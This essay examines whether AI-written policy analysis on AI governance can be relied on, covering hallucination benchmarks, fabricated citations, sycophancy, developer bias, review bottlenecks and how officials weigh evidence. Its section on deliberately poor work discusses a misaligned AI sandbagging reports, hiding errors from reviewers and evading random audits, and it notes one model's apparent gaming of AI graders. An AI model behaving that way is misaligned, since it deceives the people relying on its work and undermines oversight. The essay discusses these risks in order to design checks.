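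Uneven AI capabilities could put policy work at a disadvantage. Cotra suggested that if AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, her foundation might move its technical grants towards mathematical research, where the money would achieve more. That is sensible within safety research, but a funder who applied the same rule to its whole budget would buy policy analysis last, because AI is weaker at it. Uneven capabilities could also delay the decision to spend. Cotra worries about a case in which AI excels at safety research or manufacturing but still makes terrible mistakes in grantmaking. The foundation's staff would then see little change in their own work and might not realise that the time had come.

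### Preparing the work

An organisation learns what AI can do mostly by trying to use it. Cotra recommends repeatedly testing whether AI can take over parts of the organisation's work, and having a team that watches for when it can. An institute that has already handed its literature reviews to AI will know how to write the instructions, how long the checks take and which mistakes to expect. If it waits until an intelligence explosion to start, it will have to learn all this while facing a growing backlog of questions.

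In March 2025, some researchers on catastrophic risk described what they would build first. Their two opening examples were datasets for automating AI alignment research, and AI forecasting systems. More generally, they wanted tools that help people foresee problems, tools that help rivals reach agreements, and tools against particular dangers such as engineered diseases. For a government weighing an AI treaty, a negotiation tool might search thousands of possible agreements and estimate how each country would view them.

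They proposed to speed up the development of such tools with better training data, benchmarks and scaffolds, and by making the results easy to use. They suggested that an organisation start with tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and that AI can nearly do. A weekly summary of new evidence on chip monitoring would qualify, but a decision on whether the country should sign a treaty would not.

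They thought about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this. A commenter put the figure nearer 5%, arguing that the most useful training data, old drafts and notes, would take little time to gather because organisations keep nearly everything and could share it when needed. The researchers replied that other valuable data, such as records of international negotiations, lies outside their field. Both may be right about different organisations, since a small institute can copy its files in an afternoon but a foreign ministry might need a year to decide which negotiating records anyone may use.

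Old files are also less useful without explanations. A finished briefing shows what an analyst concluded, but not which options the analyst rejected or why a senior colleague rewrote part of it. Staff could start recording those reasons now, which would take a few minutes per report. The notes would help people judge an AI's work as well as helping the AI, because an organisation that can't describe good analysis will struggle to recognise it.

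The list of questions needs similar care. A thousand agents could work on "What should the United States do about Chinese AI?" without producing much that a committee could use. "Which of these four monitoring devices could detect a hidden training run of a given size, and what would each reveal about the owner's trade secrets?" is specific enough to investigate and check. Somebody should also rank the questions by when people must decide them, because a dull question about next year's budget may need an answer before the questions that matter most in the end.

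Outside organisations would also need people to direct the agents. If a person needs half an hour to brief an agent and read its result, they can handle 16 tasks in an eight-hour day. Directing a thousandth of OpenAI's inference capacity, about 20,000 researcher-equivalents with one task each per day, would take 1,250 such people. If each person instead directed 16 AI managers with 16 agents each, 78 people would be enough. But they would see only the managers' summaries, so they could easily miss an agent's mistake.

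Most institutes will reach this limit long before they reach the limit on chips. Ten people working directly with agents could use 160 researcher-equivalents a day, at a cost of $80,000 under the assumptions above. An organisation that can't direct more than that gains nothing from a slowdown that frees millions of researcher-equivalents.

Cotra also thinks people should do the slow work themselves now. An idea such as a US–Chinese treaty to slow AI takes years to become familiar enough for officials to consider. AI could later work out the details very quickly, but only if somebody thought to ask it to.

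### What governments have

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could do much of this, but it is very small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Weinbaum and Tellis put its working budget at about $15 million, including a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. They estimate that a minimal version of the office would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration has asked of it would take at least $84 million. IFP's later report repeats the $84 million, along with a staff of 184, and calls this a minimum, since managing a response to automated AI R&D would probably take much more.

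IFP's recommendation puts less weight on money than on giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, the right to place its staff inside AI companies, and contracts with the developers. Its examples of what the contracts could cover are computing for alignment teams, verification technology and better monitoring of models. Congress would have to add AI labour for policy analysis if it wanted that too.

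Even the $84 million version would spend most of its money on people. Weinbaum and Tellis set the computing budget at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million a year, and intend it for testing models. If CAISI used all of it for policy analysis instead, at $500 a day, it would get about 11,400 days of work, or what 50 people could do in a year. That would be a useful addition to 184 staff, but far from the abundance envisaged in the argument for a slowdown.

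The office's position has worsened since the spring. It has had no permanent director since July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His predecessor had lasted only days. The government has also renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the office has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics will shape its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

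Money alone therefore wouldn't make CAISI a source of trusted policy reports. An office that can't publish could use AI to write an excellent comparison of verification methods that the congressional committee might never see.

However, support for a larger office is fairly broad. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a Republican's bill in June to put the office into law and authorise its funding. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls for more capacity, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the office, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

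The government can find larger sums for AI. In July it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), about sixty times the annual budget IFP recommends for CAISI. Some of the computing could in principle serve policy analysts, if the government counted their work as research.

CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News. Weinbaum and Tellis calculate that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. Both offices mainly evaluate AI systems, so even the British figure is weak evidence of how much AI labour a government could put to work on strategy.

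Governments may find it easier to get money for AI than permission to use it. Cotra said that many small rules make it harder for governments to adopt AI than for companies, and worried about regulators with "horses and buggies" overseeing companies with fast cars. Officials need time to approve a tool for official documents, buy it and train staff, but they can do most of that now with current models.

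### Who should run the analysis?

Letting the developers do the work would be simplest. They have the newest models and the chips, and their staff know the models' faults. Nobody would have to move a dangerous model to another organisation or wait for a foundation to approve a budget. Wiblin thought company leaders who were nervous about the effects of AI might welcome an outsider with a finished plan for using their computing power. Cotra was less confident, because a company could earn more from ordinary products or use the labour to gain power for itself.

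Much of the analysis would concern the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic would be subject to any inspections that the committee chose, so their report on verification could be accurate and still leave out the method that would burden them most. A legislator would find that omission much harder to notice than a false number. If one company were also far ahead, outsiders might have no model good enough to check its work. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power, or a particular advantage in persuasion.

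Even with independent access, a think tank that uses Claude to study rules for Anthropic depends on a model that Anthropic trained and can withdraw. It should at least put the same question to models from two or three developers, though the models may share some biases. Running an open-weight model on its own chips would keep the think tank's questions private, which matters if it is working on rules that developers oppose.

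Security is the best argument against wide access. Every organisation with a dangerous model is another place where someone could misuse it. In June, Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards good enough for the general release of a model with Mythos's hacking abilities, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. But policy analysts need neither those abilities nor the model's weights. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and block dangerous requests, while the analysts chose the questions and published the answers.

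That arrangement seems better than either extreme, if the contract protects the analysts. It should bar the developer from cutting off access because it dislikes a conclusion, and from changing a report before publication except to remove security secrets. The government staff IFP plans to place inside the companies would need similar protection, since people who rely on a company's cooperation may hesitate to embarrass it.

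CAISI's recent troubles are a reason not to give all the access to one government office either. Congress could fund the same access for its own research staff and for several universities and think tanks with different politics. This would cost more and duplicate some work, but neither a company nor the White House could then suppress an unwelcome answer by stopping one report.

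## Could AI-written policy reports be relied on?

Three think tanks with different politics and equal access to the best models could still make the same mistake in their reports to the congressional committee. Their reports on verifying a US–Chinese limit on automated AI R&D might contain false statements, agree with whoever commissioned them, or favour the company that trained the model. The model might also have done poor work on purpose. People can check for all of these faults, but each check catches only some of them, and the hardest faults to find take experts the most time.

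### False statements and invented references

A model that doesn't know a fact can either decline to answer or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and the social sciences. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

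The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, higher than the OpenAI model it replaced.

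A reader of a finished report sees only the answers the model gave, so the table converts the October figures into results per 100 questions. The row for Opus follows from its overall score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
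| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Opus gave the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Argon answered only half the questions, and nearly all its answers were right. An institute might use a model like Opus to search for evidence and one like Argon to check the facts. A low error rate isn't enough on its own, because a model can get one by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be of little use to a policy analyst, has the lowest rate, 1%, on one of Artificial Analysis' rankings.

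These figures don't mean that a fifth of the statements in a policy report would be false. The questions are hard, and an analyst would normally give the model the relevant documents. But models often fall short even with documents. GDP.pdf tests models on professional questions that they answer from 100 long documents. The best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, met all the experts' criteria on 33.2% of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

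A model could get that score with answers that are mostly right. If a task had twelve criteria and a model met each one 91% of the time, it would meet all twelve on only about a third of tasks (0.91^12 ≈ 32%). But the criteria include footnotes and exclusions, and missing one exclusion can reverse a recommendation. For example, a treaty that limits training "except for national security purposes" is very different from one without that exception.

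Hallucination rates have sometimes fallen quickly. On an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Accuracy also rose by four points, so the improvement didn't come only from declining to answer more often. The rise to 59% in November shows that an institute has to test each new version and can't assume it will be better.

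It should also prefer outside tests to the developer's own. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. An analyst who copied the original figure on the first afternoon would have used a wrong number.

Invented references are the most visible result of guessing. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report for a Canadian provincial government on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several studies that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers. The same year, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented references, and a US government report on children's health cited nonexistent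 studies. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from governments around the world, including South Africa's.

The problem continued despite the publicity. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that appeared to contain many AI fabrications (The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026)). In July, The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) found the same fault in papers that PwC used to attract clients in the Middle East. In November, Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reported an accusation that one Accenture paper contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

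Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they include only the reports in which somebody noticed a mistake, but they are evidence of how well organisations check AI's work. A false reference is about the easiest mistake to find, since a reader only has to look for the study. Large firms with money, staff and reputations to protect still published false references, so they would probably have published subtler errors too.

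### Agreement with whoever asks

AI models tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cotra warned of it in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Much of it comes from training models on people's approval, which also rewards persuasive white papers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because it made the model too flattering. This happened partly because OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

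Policy analysis is especially exposed to this because the people who commission it often already have a position. An adviser to a senator who opposes monitoring equipment might ask, "What are the main reasons that equipment inside Chinese data centres would fail?" The model could give ten accurate reasons, all with real references, and never mention that the alternative to the equipment is worse. The adviser would be the person least likely to notice the omission.

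An institute can test for this before it relies on a model. It could give the model the same evidence 200 times, saying in half the requests that the reader supports the equipment and in the other half that the reader opposes it. If the model recommends the equipment 70% of the time to supporters and 40% of the time to opponents, the reader's opinion has shifted the result by 30 percentage points. Reports for supporters and opponents could legitimately answer different objections, but they should give the same estimated chance of detecting a violation.

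Artificial Analysis now gives models a general rating on a quality it describes as "truthful, acknowledges uncertainty, non-sycophantic". But a model that avoids sycophancy on medical questions could still be sycophantic on political ones, so the institute should run the test on its own subject. It can also reduce the problem by having someone with no stake in the answer write the model's instructions, and by publishing them with the report.

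### Favouring the developer

A developer chooses the training data, writes the guidelines for a model's behaviour and decides which answers to reward. Each of these choices could unintentionally bias the model towards the developer's views on AI policy. If Anthropic's staff find Anthropic's arguments about pacing convincing, they may rate answers that repeat those arguments as better reasoned. The bias could be worst on the committee's own subject, inspections of AI developers.

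Bias towards a model's own developer is hard to test for, because if Claude gives a low rating to a rule that burdens Anthropic, the rule may simply be bad. A fairer test would use two models from different companies and two versions of the same rule, one naming each company. The ratings below, out of ten, are invented.

| | Rule names Anthropic | Rule names OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's average rating | 6.0 | 6.8 |
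| GPT's average rating | 6.6 | 6.2 |

If the rule were less suitable for Anthropic, both models should rate the Anthropic version lower. Here Claude rates it 0.8 points lower and GPT rates it 0.4 points higher, so each model favours its own developer. The 1.2-point gap measures their combined favouritism, but not how much each model contributes.

This test would miss any bias that comes from an interest the companies share. Anthropic and OpenAI might both prefer light inspections, and their models might both underrate strict ones. All four ratings would then be too low, and the gap between them could be zero. To detect this bias, the institute would have to compare the models with human experts who have no ties to the industry. An open-weight model is only a partial substitute, because the rules might also cover its developer.

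Omissions could hide such a bias, and models do leave things out. On a test of questions about software code, the GPT-6.2 version of OpenAI's Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to omit key facts, according to Artificial Analysis. Nothing suggests that self-interest caused those omissions.

### Deliberately poor work

The most troubling possibility is that an AI deliberately does worse work than it could. A misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its users' aims, might try to mislead them. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that this is mainly a problem for alignment research, where people would be asking a system to fix itself without knowing whether it was helping or undermining them. Using AI for other problems seemed easier to him.

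Cotra disagreed, because a system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have reason to do bad work on defences against disease. It would also have reason to undermine tools that help people think more clearly, because those people might realise that it was misaligned. The same argument applies to strategic advice. A good report on verification would help governments detect and hold back secret AI development, and such a system might want to prevent that.

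How much this matters depends on how likely near-human systems are to be misaligned. Wiblin pointed out that people who think alignment is the easier part of the problem will be inclined to trust AI on everything else. Cotra accepted that the strategy becomes much more attractive if early systems are aligned. But in her version people don't know at the start whether they are, so they need a way to reach the point where they can rely on the results.

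Deliberate errors are much harder to find than accidental ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of a report's 200 factual claims at random. If ten of the 200 are false by accident, the reviewer has about a 66% chance of finding at least one and becoming suspicious. If one is false on purpose, the chance is 10%, and it would be lower if the model could predict which claims people tend to check.

A good record on other subjects is weaker evidence than usual that an AI's reports on AI controls can be trusted. A misaligned model would have no reason to distort reports on fishing quotas, for example, and its accuracy there would make people less careful when it wrote about AI controls. Reliability therefore needs to be tested on subjects where a misaligned model would gain from misleading readers.

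### What each check can catch

**Traceable sources** are the remedy for invented references. Each factual claim links to the exact passage cited for it. A simple program can confirm that the document exists and contains the quoted words. A person then has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, since a study of American hospitals proves little about Canadian ones. Checking 200 references at three minutes each takes ten hours, and it doesn't reveal which studies the model left out.

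**Recomputing the model** means having someone rebuild the report's calculations from the written description, ideally without seeing the original code. This catches mistakes in formulas and miscopied figures, but not bad assumptions. Anyone who recomputed the earlier comparison of surveillance and monitoring equipment would have confirmed its detection rates without noticing that it wrongly treated the two as alternatives.

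**Independent analyses** by models from different developers can reveal mistakes peculiar to one model and some kinds of favouritism. The institute should give each model the raw question without showing it the other models' answers. If Claude recommends the equipment and Gemini recommends surveillance, at least one of them is wrong or they are relying on different assumptions, so reviewers know to examine that disagreement.

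Agreement between models is much less informative, because they may have made the same mistake. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods and hire people to rate answers by similar standards. If a widely repeated article exaggerates what a monitoring device can detect, every model may have learned the exaggeration.

If three models each chose the wrong one of two options 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. A unanimous answer would be right about 98% of the time.

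If a shared fault makes all three models wrong in 10% of cases, and each errs independently in 11% of the rest, each is still wrong 20% of the time overall. But all three are wrong together in about 10% of cases, and a unanimous answer is right about 86% of the time. Agreement from two more models therefore raises the reader's confidence from 80% to 86%, not to 98%, and adding a hundred more models would not remove the shared fault.

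**Published forecasts** let people judge a model by its results. For example, a report might give a 70% chance that two governments will hold talks by June. In June, anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the talks took place, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. This forecast would score 0.3² = 0.09 if the talks took place and 0.7² = 0.49 if they did not.

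People can learn almost nothing about a model's accuracy from one forecast, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A hundred forecasts are enough to reveal a fairly large fault. If a model gives a hundred events a 70% chance each and only 60 happen, the shortfall is a little over two standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. Scores can help people choose a model for later reports, but they come too late to correct the first report. A misaligned model could also forecast honestly on everything that people can score by June and still mislead them about 2035.

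**Expert review** can catch the widest range of faults. An expert on arms control can notice a missing option, an unrealistic view of what China would accept, or a question that the report should have addressed. Experts are scarce, they make mistakes, and good writing can persuade them, but they are the best available protection against faults that none of the other checks can find.

### The limit that human review sets

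If a government assembled 50 expert reviewers who each worked 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, they would have 24,000 hours in total. At 20 hours per report, they could review at most 1,200 reports, however many AI wrote.

| Change to the arrangement | Reports passed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| Two experts review every report separately | 600 |
| Software does half of each review | 2,400 |
| The reviewers have a year instead of 12 weeks | 5,200 |
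| Each report gets 100 hours instead of 20 | 240 |

The need for expertise lowers these totals further. If only five of the 50 reviewers understand China's AI policy, those five can pass 120 reports on it in 12 weeks, and the other 45 can't help them much.

Even so, 1,200 reports is far more than a legislature could use in three months. A committee needs perhaps a few dozen, so the reviewers could spend 100 hours or more on each. The limit on review time matters more for the research behind the reports. If the comparison of verification methods draws on 3,000 AI-written studies of particular devices, treaties and budgets, the reviewers won't have time to read most of them. Errors in the unread studies would pass into a summary that looks carefully checked.

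Reviewers could read only the best drafts, but someone has to choose them. If an AI system picks 1,200 out of 100,000, it may pick the drafts that are most persuasive to AI systems. A random selection would avoid that, but reviewers would waste much of their time on mediocre work.

The full-year row contains the best argument in this area for a slowdown. Developers could already supply more AI labour than the reviewers can handle. More chips can't give the same 50 reviewers more hours, but extra months would.

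There is some evidence from science that the scarce resource does move in this way. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with records of how people use Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble noted in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Respondents also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

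Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as experiments and validation become the bottleneck. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview that tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they save, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Neither weakness explains the growing backlog very well, since a company promoting AI would have little reason to invent it.

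Policy analysts could face a worse bottleneck than chemists, who can eventually test a hypothesis in a laboratory. Reviewers of a treaty proposal must rely mostly on arguments and precedents. Scientists in the survey also reported a tendency towards safer questions. If policy analysts had the same tendency, they would use AI to produce more studies of familiar options and overlook unusual ones that might work.

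*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by researchers connected with OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The most demanding AI work therefore takes the most time from the people with the rarest knowledge. The study can't count the checks that scientists made outside ChatGPT, so the true share of requests they checked may be higher.

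### Can AI do the reviewing?

People who don't trust a model to write a report have no obvious reason to trust one that approves it. But some kinds of AI review need very little trust, because people can confirm the result much faster than they could have found it. For example, an AI reviewer might report that a device's maker claims a 60% detection rate and the draft says 90%. A person can check this in a minute by comparing the two passages.

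If an AI reviewer finds no errors, the report may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed something or concealed it. A government therefore can't treat the lack of reported errors as proof of quality. It can still use any number of AI critics, including ones it distrusts, to find faults. But experts have to spend time checking false alarms, and a badly behaved critic could raise more than they can handle, so it makes sense to drop a critic whose complaints are usually wrong.

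People can also test an AI reviewer before they rely on it. When Artificial Analysis replaced the AI systems that check answers in its benchmarks, it chose the new one for its strong agreement with human judgement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' overall scores changed by less than a point after the switch. An institute could similarly have an AI reviewer mark old reports that experts have already marked, then compare the results.

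For a harder test, staff might hide 20 mistakes in a batch of reports and give the batch to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer finds 16 of them, its success rate is 80%. If it also finds eight real errors, the batch probably contained about 8 / 0.8 = 10, of which about two remain. This estimate works only if the real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Mistakes that a capable model had hidden on purpose would probably be harder to find.

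AI reviewers may also be less reliable if the writing model has learned what they like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this has already happened. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one user's judgement. If he is right, a reviewer that agreed with experts on last year's reports could be too generous to this year's. Institutes would need to repeat the tests on reports from each new writing model.

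Random audits let human reviewers assess the reliability of more reports than they can read, without assuming that the AI reviewer is honest. If an AI reviewer approves 20,000 reports, people can choose 1,200 of them at random, after the texts are final, and review those fully. If they find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.25% of the 20,000 reports, or roughly 50, contain one.

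The result depends on how well the experts recognise serious errors. If they recognise only half of them, the limit rises to about 100 reports. If some errors are too subtle for any expert to recognise, the audit can't detect them. An average can also hide the most important failure, because a misaligned system would need to spoil only the one report that a treaty depended on.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the choice is between constantly checking everything, which slows the work down, and not checking, which risks giving AI systems the power to take over. Governments don't have to make the same choice for every report. They could accept AI review with random audits for a summary of last month's chip prices, where a mistake would do little harm and somebody could correct it later. The comparison of verification methods needs the full 100 hours of human work, because an error in it could leave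 a secret AI programme undetected for years.

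## Would policymakers trust the reports and act on them?

A comparison of verification methods could pass 100 hours of expert review and still not affect what the congressional committee does. A report deserves trust if its claims are sound and it accurately states what remains uncertain, but decision-makers may trust or distrust it for other reasons. Members might dismiss a sound report because one of the companies they want to regulate trained the model that wrote it, or accept a bad one because it supports a bill they already like. Members who believe a good report still need time on the agenda, money and votes to act on it.

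More analysis will change little unless a shortage of analysis is part of what holds policy back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two reasons why governments did so little about AI at first. Most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology and were hard to convince that it needed special rules. Even those willing to regulate had trouble designing rules, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Better analysis might have helped with the second problem. On the first, Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview finally made the risks undeniable after years of argument had failed to. But he is lobbying for his own proposals. Experiments on officials are more neutral evidence, although most concern small local decisions.

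### What officials do with evidence

The most encouraging results come from Brazil, where mayors have a great deal of direct power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments there. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real trial, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it on average, and by more if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

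The second experiment measured what the mayors did. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's municipality sent them by ten percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so being invited raised adoption by about four points on average (0.379 × 10).

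That is a good result for a short talk. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the mayors' own national association hosted the event. An inspection regime for data centres would be expensive and disputed, and no comparable association could vouch for it to both Republicans and Democrats, let alone to China.

American cities often did not act even on the results of their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which redesigns government letters and emails to get a better response. City staff had helped to design the changes, which cost little, and received a short, non-technical report on the results. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases.

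| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Result was negative | 25% |
| Result was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Result was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Trial used a new letter or email | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Trial changed an existing letter or email | 67% (14 of 21) |

If all 73 trials had produced significant positive results and cities had adopted them at the 30% rate, total adoption would have risen by only three points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the low adoption to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because the letter already has staff and a budget, but a new letter needs someone to keep sending it after the trial ends. Ignorance of the results doesn't explain it, since in 15 cases city staff said, sometimes years later, that they remembered the result, and in 14 of them they were right. When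 the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, a key answer was for leaders to make adoption a priority, and stronger evidence came near the bottom.

They also re-analysed the Brazilian data and found that the talk seemed to have a larger effect in cities that already sent tax letters. If the same is true of AI policy, policymakers are much more likely to act on a report that recommends changing an existing reporting rule than on one that recommends a new inspectorate. Most ideas for verifying an international agreement call for new institutions.

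Officials also misread evidence in predictable ways. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. The policymakers expected larger effects from programmes than the researchers did and were more certain, although they knew the programmes less well. All three groups gave more weight to good news than to bad, and too little to how precise a result was.

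The standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result is

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate), with *k* = *v*₀² / (*v*₀² + *v*₁²)

where *v*₀ is the standard deviation of the old belief and *v*₁ that of the new result. Suppose a legislator thinks a monitoring device would catch 40% of violations, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a report puts the figure at 60%. If the report's standard deviation is 5 points, *k* is 0.8 and the legislator should move to 56%. If it is 20 points, *k* is 0.2 and the right answer is 44%. A legislator who ignored precision might move to 50% in both cases, and so believe the weak report too much and the strong one too little.

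Respondents took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A report on monitoring devices could likewise say how many devices engineers had tested and for how long next to each estimated detection rate.

A newer experiment suggests that officials barely notice the quality of a study. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of hypothetical programmes and asked which, if either, they would recommend (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Each programme came with 15 facts, which the researchers varied at random.

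| Change in what officials read | Change in the chance of recommending the programme |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

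Officials even thought a study was more rigorous when it reported a large effect. They were also over ten percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. In the earlier example, monitoring equipment raised the chance of detecting a violation from 51% to about 73%. That increase could be written as "22 percentage points higher" or "43% better". The second version would probably win more support, so an AI system whose training rewarded approval could learn to choose that wording.

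Only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues contacted took part, and most were Democrats, so the exact figures may not apply to Congress. But Vivalt and Coville also found that people neglect precision, and DellaVigna and colleagues found that strong results made little difference to adoption. So an institute that spends months making its report more reliable should not expect officials to give it more weight.

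How much weight policymakers give a report may depend on who recommends it. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it. This can be reasonable, since a local expert may know why a programme that worked elsewhere would fail in their area. A respected arms-control negotiator who has read an AI-written report and will defend it may therefore help the institute more than another thousand AI analysts would.

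### Does an AI label put people off?

Officials seem to accept AI-written analysis if experts have reviewed it. Burlacu's *GenAI* describes an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between summaries of scientific evidence that differed in cost, delivery time and producer. The producer was a group of experts, an AI system alone, or an AI system with expert review. The registered design, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, dates the experiment to July–October 2025. The policymakers strongly disliked summaries by AI alone, even after allowing for savings in money and time. At the same cost and speed, they preferred AI with expert review to experts working without AI. They were also more willing to accept AI's involvement if the description said the model had been validated for this kind of work.

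Expert review therefore makes a report more reliable and officials more likely to trust it. But the number of available reviewers limits how many of the reports officials most want can be produced. An institute could be tempted to have an expert skim a report and sign it, which would gain much of the same trust without making the report reliable.

The public may care less about the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant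 difference between the three groups.

These readers risked nothing by agreeing. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it, and finds a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. An official who funds the wrong monitoring equipment might have to explain the choice at a hearing, where saying that experts reviewed it is a better defence than saying that a model recommended it.

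Hiding AI's role could backfire. In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) asked 366 readers of food-policy research in eleven countries to rate summaries written by researchers or by ChatGPT. Readers gave ChatGPT's summaries lower ratings, even though those summaries were easier to read, unless a note disclosed that AI had written them. The note also said that the researchers had checked the text and took full responsibility for it, so it may have worked for the same reason as expert review did in Italy. The study used a 2023 model, whose style may have been easier to recognise than that of current models.

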